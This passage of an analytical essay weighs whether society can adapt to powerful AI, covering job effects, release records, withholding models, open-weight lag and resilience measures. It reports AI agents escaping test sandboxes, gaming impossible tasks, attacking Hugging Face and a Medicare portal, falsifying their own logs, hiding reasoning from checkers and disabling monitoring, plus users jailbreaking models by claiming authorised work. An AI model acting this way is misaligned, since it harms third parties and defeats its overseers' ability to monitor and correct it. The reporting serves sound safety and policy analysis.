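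The evidence on whether anything like this has begun is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment among young American workers had fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI, compared with less exposed jobs. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, have lost a substantial number of jobs. But they also cite studies in which AI modestly helped professionals in many occupations and mostly did not replace them.

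It is also unclear how much of the fall in young people's employment AI caused. Interest rates were rising when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and higher rates make companies hire less.

AI may have made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it does not appear to have caused mass unemployment. Precautions can't have done much to prevent it, since employers have been free to replace junior staff with AI. The likely reasons are that AI still cannot do most whole jobs unaided and that companies reorganise slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Amodei's five-year prediction runs until 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong.

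### The alarm over GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said people might use such models to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published only a small version at first and released larger ones in stages over the next nine months.

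When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is now a standard example of a false alarm, and it would seem feeble to anyone who uses a current chatbot.

OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably didn't prevent much harm. Two graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, over two months before OpenAI released it, and no wave of abuse followed. A better explanation for the lack of abuse is that GPT-2 wrote too badly to be worth the trouble when people could write spam cheaply themselves. The staged release did give researchers time to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text, but this made little difference to the outcome.

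OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was premature, but it described a real kind of harm. Later models made it easy to mass-produce plausible text, and the volunteers who maintain open-source software now have to deal with large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. Society has coped with this, though people have lost some time to it.

### Deception in the 2024 elections

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that fake images, videos and voices would mislead huge numbers of voters. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, partly because nearly three billion people were due to vote.

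Some people have tried to manipulate elections with AI. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. But Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) examined 78 cases of political AI content from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their speeches. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. They wrote in a 2025 guide that the risk of AI manipulating elections had not materialised.

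Precautions are a more plausible explanation here than with GPT-2. In the month before the American election, Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of the leading candidates, and ChatGPT rejected over 250,000. American regulators fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million and banned AI voices in unsolicited automated calls. These measures may have deterred misuse.

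Still, anyone determined to make a fake could have downloaded an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, which had been public since 2022, so the companies' refusals can't be the full explanation. Political lies were already plentiful, and people mostly believe the ones that suit them, so making lies easier to produce may not have changed many votes. This explanation suggests that society was robust to this particular shock. It doesn't apply well to harms that require something hard to obtain, such as a working exploit or a dangerous virus.

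Choosing GPT-2 and the 2024 elections as examples also involves some hindsight, since both are famous because the feared harm did not happen. Other effects of AI came with little warning. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* mentions the popularity of AI companions and the cases of "AI psychosis", in which flattering chatbots seem to have fed users' delusions. It also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 forecasts about AI technology were strikingly accurate, was much less successful at predicting its social effects. If people are bad at predicting how AI will affect society, that is a reason to doubt confident reassurance as well as confident alarm.

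### Attackers do not have to wait

A hospital that wants to use AI may need a budget, a contract, legal advice and months of training, while a criminal needs none of these. The slowest stage in Narayanan and Kapoor's account therefore protects people far better from bad products than from attackers.

They now largely accept this for hacking. In their September essay, they say that unusual properties of cyberoffence let agents carry it out on their own, and that widespread attacks might soon become possible. They call for urgent action to help defenders.

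Suppose criminals learn to use a new model within two months, but hospitals take two years to install the defences it makes possible. The hospitals are then exposed for 22 months, even if the defences work perfectly once installed. Slower adoption across society sounds reassuring when the subject is jobs, but it would lengthen this period of exposure.

*Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* argues in partial reply that attackers have habits, bosses and limited ambitions. Before assuming that a new model will cause more attacks, it makes sense to ask which attackers lacked the ability it offers and what they would do with it. Attackers had exploited only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, which gives this argument some support.

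The absence of catastrophic cyberattacks may not last, though. Lawfare notes that people have predicted them since the early days of the web, and that they have not happened because major operations are hard to organise. AI may remove that obstacle. For example, if an attack once needed 20 skilled people who trusted each other, a gang with good AI agents might need only two.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that AI agents make cyberattacks feasible for novices. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on the progress a different model had made in a system, which suggests that a partly repaired break-in could help the next attacker. But RAND warns that common hacking tests use undefended systems, and recommends adding defenders who can detect an attack and respond. A novice who can break into an undefended test system might still fail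 against a bank, though a small clinic without security staff is more like the test system.

### What fifty safe releases would prove

For many people, the most persuasive argument that society can absorb powerful AI is that companies have released one powerful model after another and civilisation has survived. How much this proves depends on how many releases there have been and how similar they were.

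Suppose there have been 50 major releases, none of which caused a catastrophe, and that each carried the same independent risk p. The chance of 50 safe releases in a row is then (1 − p)⁵⁰. To find the highest risk that the record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The record of 50 safe releases is compatible with a risk of up to 5.8 per cent per release. At any higher risk, the chance of 50 safe releases in a row would have been less than one in 20. It would take 299 safe releases to bring the limit below 1 per cent.

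This figure is an upper limit. The true risk could be a thousandth of that, and other knowledge can justify a much lower figure. We can be confident that a spelling checker won't end civilisation without seeing 299 safe releases, because nobody can think of a way it would. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that finds flaws in hospital software, because people can easily describe how it could cause a catastrophe.

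The assumption that all releases were alike is also too generous. GPT-2 could not have hacked a bank however many people had it, so its safe release is almost no evidence that a model that can would be safe to release. If only the last five of the 50 releases were similar enough to the next one to count, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45 per cent. Past releases would then rule out very little, and the argument would have to depend on what people know about the model and the systems it could damage.

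The security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have similarly warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (quoted in The Guardian's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, 2026).

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives a reason why the record might change. He thinks AI agents are now much more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects people from a sudden AI takeover but will not last forever. Companies are trying hard to close it because customers want reliable products. Society's past safety may therefore have come partly from unreliability that developers are working to fix.

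Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory further weakens the record as evidence. If a technology's effects take decades to appear, most effects of the 2024 and 2025 models are still to come, and two quiet years are not strong evidence that they will be harmless. The record is more informative about fast harms, such as a wave of hacking in the weeks after a release, than about slow ones, such as staff forgetting how to work without AI.

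### Common ground with *AI 2027*

In the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes far more capable than people. The two groups became known for their opposing views. In November 2025 they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement.

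The two groups' most important agreement is that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, but that things will not be normal at all if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. By strong AGI, they mean AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

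The statement in Asterisk says that nobody should let current AI control critical systems on its own, that companies should have to disclose their safety measures, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Both groups think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because it helps defenders. They also agree that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

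Some of their shared expectations were too cautious. They thought AI might master the existing benchmarks, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. A model using a special setup scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That expectation is already out of date in mathematics. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites AI systems that have produced new proofs for problems people had worked on for years, and an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in geometry.

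Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a computer can check a proof, but a new drug or a reorganised factory has to work in the real world. This is their main remaining disagreement with the other group. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI will need long practice in the real world, which limits how fast anyone can build it, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. When they signed the statement, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively.

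They also differ over what would keep a strong AGI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on outside controls, such as limited access and monitoring. *AI 2027* agrees that these can work for weaker systems but expects them to fail against an AI far more capable than the people watching it, so it considers reliable alignment essential.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. Their case therefore covers a very wide range of weaker systems, but not the sudden release of strong AGI. The hypothetical model M, which finds flaws that experts miss but cannot manage a month-long project, would fall within that range. Both groups would call M a normal technology, but a hospital with unpatched software would still have reason to fear its release.

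## Does keeping a model unreleased avoid the danger?

The obvious way to keep M from that hospital's attackers is not to release it. Mills reported for Axios on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both debating internally whether to stop releasing their strongest models to the public. Mills's sources said that staff had trouble controlling these models even in the companies' own tests.

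Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, is part of the problem. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating on them. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model wrote before it acted, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for whoever is checking.

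Not everyone believes these warnings. One reader of Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) wondered if the companies were repeating a warning they issue before every major launch. The suspicion has some basis. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* described a fortnight in which both companies warned that AI was outpacing regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. But employees also made their companies look bad by telling Mills that their executives were out of touch with the risks and might put profit first.

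### The options under debate

Some insiders think researchers will find a way to control the strongest models. Others doubt it and want companies to stop training new ones. There are several compromises between fully releasing models and ending training altogether.

| Option | What the public gets | Main dangers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Release with the riskiest skills restricted | Most of the model's abilities | Users who get around the restrictions |
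| Narrow products | Tools for particular fields, such as mathematics | Accidents inside the company, theft, some misuse of the tools |
| Internal use only | Whatever results the company shares | Accidents inside the company, theft, misuse by insiders |
| No further training | Nothing new | Existing models, and new ones from rivals |

OpenAI chose the first option for its Astra model. In August it slowed the release because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three weeks later it said it would release the model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

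Anthropic already has a model, Model 2, that it uses only internally. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic says it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release, so it didn't necessarily withhold Model 2 because it judged the model too dangerous.

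The safety of a narrow product depends on how it is built. If a company sells a mathematics service that runs its most general model behind a filter, a user who defeats the filter gets access to the general model. A smaller model trained only for mathematics would have fewer capabilities to misuse, but it might also be worse at mathematics.

An OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the employees' fears, told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. It said it might slow down or hold models back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

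### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence for Anthropic's point is an incident at its rival OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, in environments meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped those environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI had never planned to release the model most responsible.

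Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI to find out why. Two worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

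Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out a way to cheat, but they believed that the scoring software would check how they had got their answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The software did not check their methods, so the cheating would have succeeded without the attack.

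Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others refused. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, always on a small scale.

The damage was modest for an attack of this size. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. Tampering would have been much worse, because people worldwide download those models. Hugging Face later said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At OpenAI, the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, though the company says customer data and products were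 unaffected.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, largely with its own AI, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and that it connected the alarm to the intrusion a day later. California's Attorney General says instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise what this meant.

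METR acknowledges that it had to rely on often-unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. METR also says that some of its drafting decisions were affected by its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It stands by its findings, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill cannot fully replace one with the power to demand evidence.

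### The Medicare portal

An earlier breach took much longer to become known. On 19 June 2026, someone gave an internal OpenAI agent the harmless task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

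OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. But OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and only by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

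Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems were potentially compromised, according to the headline of *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

The breach happened without an attacker, a public release or an unusual request. A hospital whose website has a similar flaw could be breached in the same way by a model it had never heard of.

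### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions. The state is asking the court to order changes, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations.

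According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state says OpenAI has refused to give details of the rest, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were trivial.

OpenAI disputes this picture. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published. No court has ruled on the allegations.

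OpenAI is right that it isn't alone. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that agents escaped test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The article also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In some, agents tried to create fake online identities. Those tests took place at a government institute, so giving a dangerous model to a careful outside tester does not remove the risk either.

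### How far the incidents bear on a release

These cases show that an unreleased model can harm people other than its developer. A model can damage other people's systems as soon as it can reach the internet. OpenAI's agents first did so during training, in May, so a decision about release would have come too late to prevent it. This is the best argument for the employees who want to stop training, though a pause until the test environments are secure might have much the same effect.

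Internal use can even be riskier than a hosted release in some ways. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often configure internal models differently, give them privileged access and use them for high-stakes work. OpenAI had not applied all its public safeguards to the July tests, and later found that ChatGPT's software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, Anthropic's filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' chats.

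The incidents are much weaker evidence about a general AI operating outside its developer's control. The agents relied on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention any agent copying the model's weights to another machine, which an AGI would have to do to spread like an invasive species, as Aguirre describes. The agents also got in one another's way and misunderstood the scoring.

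Releasing the model could be safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. Few customers could afford to launch tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI had, so a swarm like this might be less likely to form by accident. But nobody had told these agents to cause harm. A criminal with the same model would choose a more damaging target than a test's scoring system and, if the weights were open, could leave out every safeguard that OpenAI found so effective.

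### Theft and leaks

Withholding a model works only while nobody steals it. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 2 per cent chance each month of taking a company's strongest model. The chance that nobody has stolen it after two years is 0.98²⁴, or about 62 per cent. If three companies hold equally dangerous models and face the same independent risk, the chance that none is stolen in that time is 0.98⁷², or about 23 per cent.

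The real figures are unknown, and no theft of a leading model's weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. But people try to spy on these companies. In November, Slashdot linked to a story about a Saudi national charged over the bugging of OpenAI. A charge is not proof, and it is unclear from the headline whether the weights were a target.

The July break-in also raises the less familiar worry that a model could weaken the security around itself. Agents that can take over a research cluster might expose the weights to an outside thief, even if they never try to escape. OpenAI responded by tightening access to its weights, among other measures.

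A spy agency that steals a model's weights will probably keep them to itself, since sharing them would arm its rivals. Criminals would then not get the model, as they could if it were released, but a hostile state would have a weapon that defenders might not know exists.

### Power and scrutiny

If two or three companies keep the best AI for themselves, they gain an advantage that nobody else can buy. They can use it to write code, run experiments and build its successor, as Anthropic already does with Model 2. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns of power concentrating within the labs and of insiders misusing powerful systems without outside oversight. A few executives with AI that does expert work around the clock could outcompete other businesses or pressure a government.

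Releasing the model would spread this power unevenly, because the company would still have far more computing power than its customers and could run many more copies. A government could also spread access without a public release by requiring companies to share the model with regulators, universities and competing firms, but the model might then leak from more places.

Outsiders also learn less about a model they cannot use. When a model is public, customers complain about faults, researchers publish tests, and the company often fixes the problems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* contrasts internal AI with new medicines, for which American companies must send regulators detailed plans and results before and during trials. An AI company can use a new model on important work for months before anyone outside knows it exists.

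OpenAI's disclosures suggest that voluntary openness is not enough. Besides its long delay over Medicare, OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, according to Nolan (2026). The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

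Governments could make that compulsory without requiring any release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that most of the definitions of "deploy" it examined in existing rules could cover more than a public or commercial release, and some explicitly include internal use. But companies may resist. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that Alex Bores, a state legislator, accused OpenAI in September of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents.

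### Lost benefits and rivals

Some benefits can reach the public without the model being released. A company could use an unreleased model to design a new drug and publish the design. It could also use the model to search widely used software for flaws and report them to its maintainers, as Anthropic did while withholding Mythos Preview.

This works less well for benefits that depend on local knowledge. A company that keeps its model internal chooses which problems to work on, and it may never think of repairing an obsolete scanner in a rural hospital. The hospital's technician would think of it but has no access to the model. Such losses are hard to count because nobody sees the repairs that technicians would have made.

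Withholding a model also protects people less if a rival releases something similar. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. The company that holds back then loses customers to its rival, and defenders who trusted that company may be worse equipped than attackers who use the rival's model. Holding back still helps, because it leaves thieves and criminals with one fewer source and delays the day when they can all get such a model.

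### The value of an off switch

The main advantage of keeping a model internal is that its developer can still correct it. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the model's weights, paused some of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Nobody could have quarantined the weights if thousands of people had downloaded them. OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the company can prevent similar attacks by all its agents with one change to its own procedures.

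But someone has to notice the problem before they can switch anything off. Eight days passed between the first reported break-in at Hugging Face, on 11 July, and OpenAI's alarm. OpenAI's new rules expect staff to pause an activity within 30 minutes of the most severe alerts unless they can show that the alarm is false. That would be a great improvement if the alerts work, but Boone notes that OpenAI has since reported internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

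Switching a model off also doesn't undo what it has already done. In July some agents copied private test data into a public dataset, where other people could have saved it.

A developer can shut down a model only on machines it controls, and a model can be running elsewhere without having been released to the public. According to Axios, Anthropic told a court that it cannot control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them. A company may therefore describe a model as unreleased even though a customer has a copy that the company cannot shut down.

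Long secrecy can also make an eventual leak more harmful. Suppose a company improves a model privately for two years, and then a thief steals it and posts it online. Hospitals would face two years of progress in one day, instead of in smaller steps that each gave them a chance to find and fix some weaknesses. Like the hospital with 48 hours of fuel, they might cope with each step separately but not with all of them at once, unless they had used the two years to prepare.

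## Can society prepare in the time that a delay gives?

Delaying the release of a dangerous model helps a hospital only if somebody uses the time to make the hospital safer. They can finish before the release only if the work takes no longer than the delay.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer starts when a leading model first shows a dangerous ability and ends when almost anyone can get a model that has it. During this period, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do.

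Society has a buffer because the first model to reach a given ability is expensive and later ones are much cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. Toner adds that within a couple of years, a good gaming chip can often do what once took a world-class computing cluster.

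She concludes that nobody can keep a dangerous ability away from criminals forever. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons because making them takes a lot of enriched uranium. If the amount needed had kept falling until the traces of uranium in ordinary soil were enough, inspectors would have had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. Rules meant to contain an AI ability permanently would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time.

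Toner would rather lengthen the buffer and use it well. Developers can lengthen it by holding back open-weight releases for a while, and researchers can help by predicting dangerous abilities earlier, so that work on defences starts sooner. Her example of such prediction is running trials of how much AI helps people make biological weapons.

### How long the buffer lasts now

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly measures how long society has to prepare, because anyone can run an open model without safeguards. Barry estimated this lag for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October 2026. The best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

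The lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

The two estimates use different tests and open models, but much of the gap between them seems to come from measuring different abilities. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at four months in the first part of 2026, well below its later figure for hacking. Kimi shows the same pattern. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Kimi hacked about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. Kimi was therefore nearly five months behind at hacking when its weights came out on 4 November, but it was only 64 days behind on Raschka's general measure.

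There are at least two possible reasons for this. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi's training data, and closed models had improved unusually fast at hacking in the spring, which left other developers with more to catch up on.

Raschka's figure also depends on when it is calculated. It rose from 64 days to 93 only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model, and it will grow by one day each day until one appears.

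AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. They were closest on short tasks that tested one skill, and further behind in simulated attacks with many steps. By December, AISI thought the lag had stayed about the same. Half a year is a reasonable estimate of the lag for hacking, though a single good release could shorten it.

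The delay has already ended for the abilities that made Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview in April. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in September that similarly capable models had arrived. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues were writing for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Barry's ranking supports their assessment of the model's skill. Defenders had not finished their work by September, and in November Anthropic still knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported.

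The buffer can also end early if criminals get what they need from a hosted model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He told the models that he was doing authorised security work, and they flagged only ten violations in over 1,000 sessions. He was an unsophisticated criminal who edited his own CV on the server he was attacking from.

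On the other hand, defenders may get more time than the lag suggests, because developers often build a model months before they release it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private. But a hospital can use those extra months only if somebody tells it what is coming.

Some of the capabilities society needs to prepare for are already publicly known. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security than an earlier one, and AISI had not planted a way in. AISI turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test, as criminals would with an open model. If open models stay about half a year behind closed ones, anyone with suitable hardware might have one this good at hacking in the first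 half of 2027.

The time to prepare may be similarly short for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the risky ones.

### What defenders can finish in half a year

Some defences fit easily into six months, and others take far longer.

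| Defence | How long it takes | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a fix for a serious software flaw | Two weeks on average | Anthropic's scan of open-source projects |
| Installing fixes | Weeks or months at many companies | Alspach's report on patching |
| Changing encryption standards | Until the first half of 2027 at two well-staffed companies | Anthropic and OpenAI's plans of December 2026 |
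| Training security staff | One to three years for an apprentice, ten or more for an expert | The levels of experience AISI uses to grade its tests |
| Screening DNA orders | Over two years so far in the United States | See below |
| Reducing smoking | Decades after people widely understood the harm | Bernardi and colleagues |

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that included rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and in 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still recommending that governments improve screening. The technical work may not need two years, but a government can undo a defence that depends on policy.

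Smoking is a harsh comparison because people had to give up an addictive habit. Hospitals are slow to replace equipment because it is expensive and they expect it to last. If a hospital replaces its scanners every ten years and spreads the purchases evenly, it will replace only 5 per cent of them in six months. It could disconnect the old ones from the internet much sooner, though that would make them less convenient to use.

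Even the quickest defences may be too slow. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. This worked for six releases and cost about $1,000 each time. Half a year is enough to fix a great deal of software and to practise working without it, if people install updates promptly, but work that takes years has to begin before the dangerous model exists.

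### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues sort society's defences by when they take effect. Measures to avoid harm make it harder or riskier to misuse AI. Defensive measures stop misuse from succeeding, and remedies limit the damage when it succeeds. All three are meant for a situation in which the dangerous model is already in circulation.

The table covers a hypothetical case in which a gang uses an open-weight model to shut down hospitals' computers and demand a ransom. It adapts measures that Bernardi and colleagues suggest for attacks on essential services.

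| Type of measure | Against the gang |
|---|---|
| Avoid | Governments agree to track and prosecute such gangs across borders |
| Defend | Hospitals use AI to find and fix flaws, and warn each other about attacks |
| Remedy | Hospitals keep backup power and spare systems, and practise restoring their computers |

Suppose the gang would otherwise shut down 80 hospitals for four days each, a total of 320 lost days. If the threat of prosecution halves the number of attacks, better software stops half of those that remain, and backups halve the length of each shutdown, 20 hospitals lose two days each. The total falls to 40 days, an eighth of the original, even though each measure only halves the harm.

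Cutting the number of attacks from 80 to 20 would help little against an engineered disease, since one successful attack could start a pandemic. Defences would have to focus on preventing any attack or containing the outbreak very early.

Knowing what to do is also not enough. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the people who must act may not understand the danger, that their institutions may lack money or skill, and that some measures need several countries to cooperate. The measures in the table's first row depend most on such cooperation, while a hospital can start on much of the last row by itself.

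### Measuring readiness

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to show how prepared a country is. They suggest measuring vulnerability to hacking by how heavily a country relies on digital services and how many serious attacks it suffers. Measures of coping capacity could include how quickly organisations install fixes and how many security professionals the country has, roughly estimated from the number of users of the programming site GitHub. Measures of adaptive capacity could include security standards and the supply of newly trained staff. Assessors could use public statistics, send questionnaires to officials or ask outside experts.

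Gandhi and colleagues tried to assess Australia's preparedness. They found several things it could improve, such as medical stockpiles, the screening of purchases that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and security practices across government. But they could not tell whether Australia was ready, because nobody has defined what counts as ready. Many of their figures were international rankings, and a country can rank near the top even if every country is badly prepared.

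Assessors would also need drills and stress tests, because even good figures of this kind would not show how long a country's hospitals can manage without computers.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extended the framework to companies that sell AI agents. They wrote 16 indicators, including how widely a company's agents are used, how quickly someone can halt them, and whether the company repairs the harm they cause. They then searched 21 of Microsoft's public documents for evidence of each indicator.

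Microsoft did best where resilience also helps it sell products, such as security tools and controls over what each agent may access. Its coverage was weaker on emergency shutdowns, help for people its agents harm, public reporting of incidents, and limits it would commit to in advance. Risk thresholds came up more often than any other subject, but frequent mention did not guarantee a firm commitment. Simons and colleagues could not check whether Microsoft does what it describes or does more than it publishes. They expect other companies with similar incentives to have similar gaps, but have tested only Microsoft.

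Bengio and colleagues judged in 2026 that efforts to build resilience were uneven and largely untested. One explanation they give, which Simons and colleagues highlight, is that the benefits are spread so widely that each organisation tends to invest too little. For example, a hospital that pays for better security also protects the hospitals it exchanges records with, but those hospitals don't help pay for it.

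### Restricting access or building resilience

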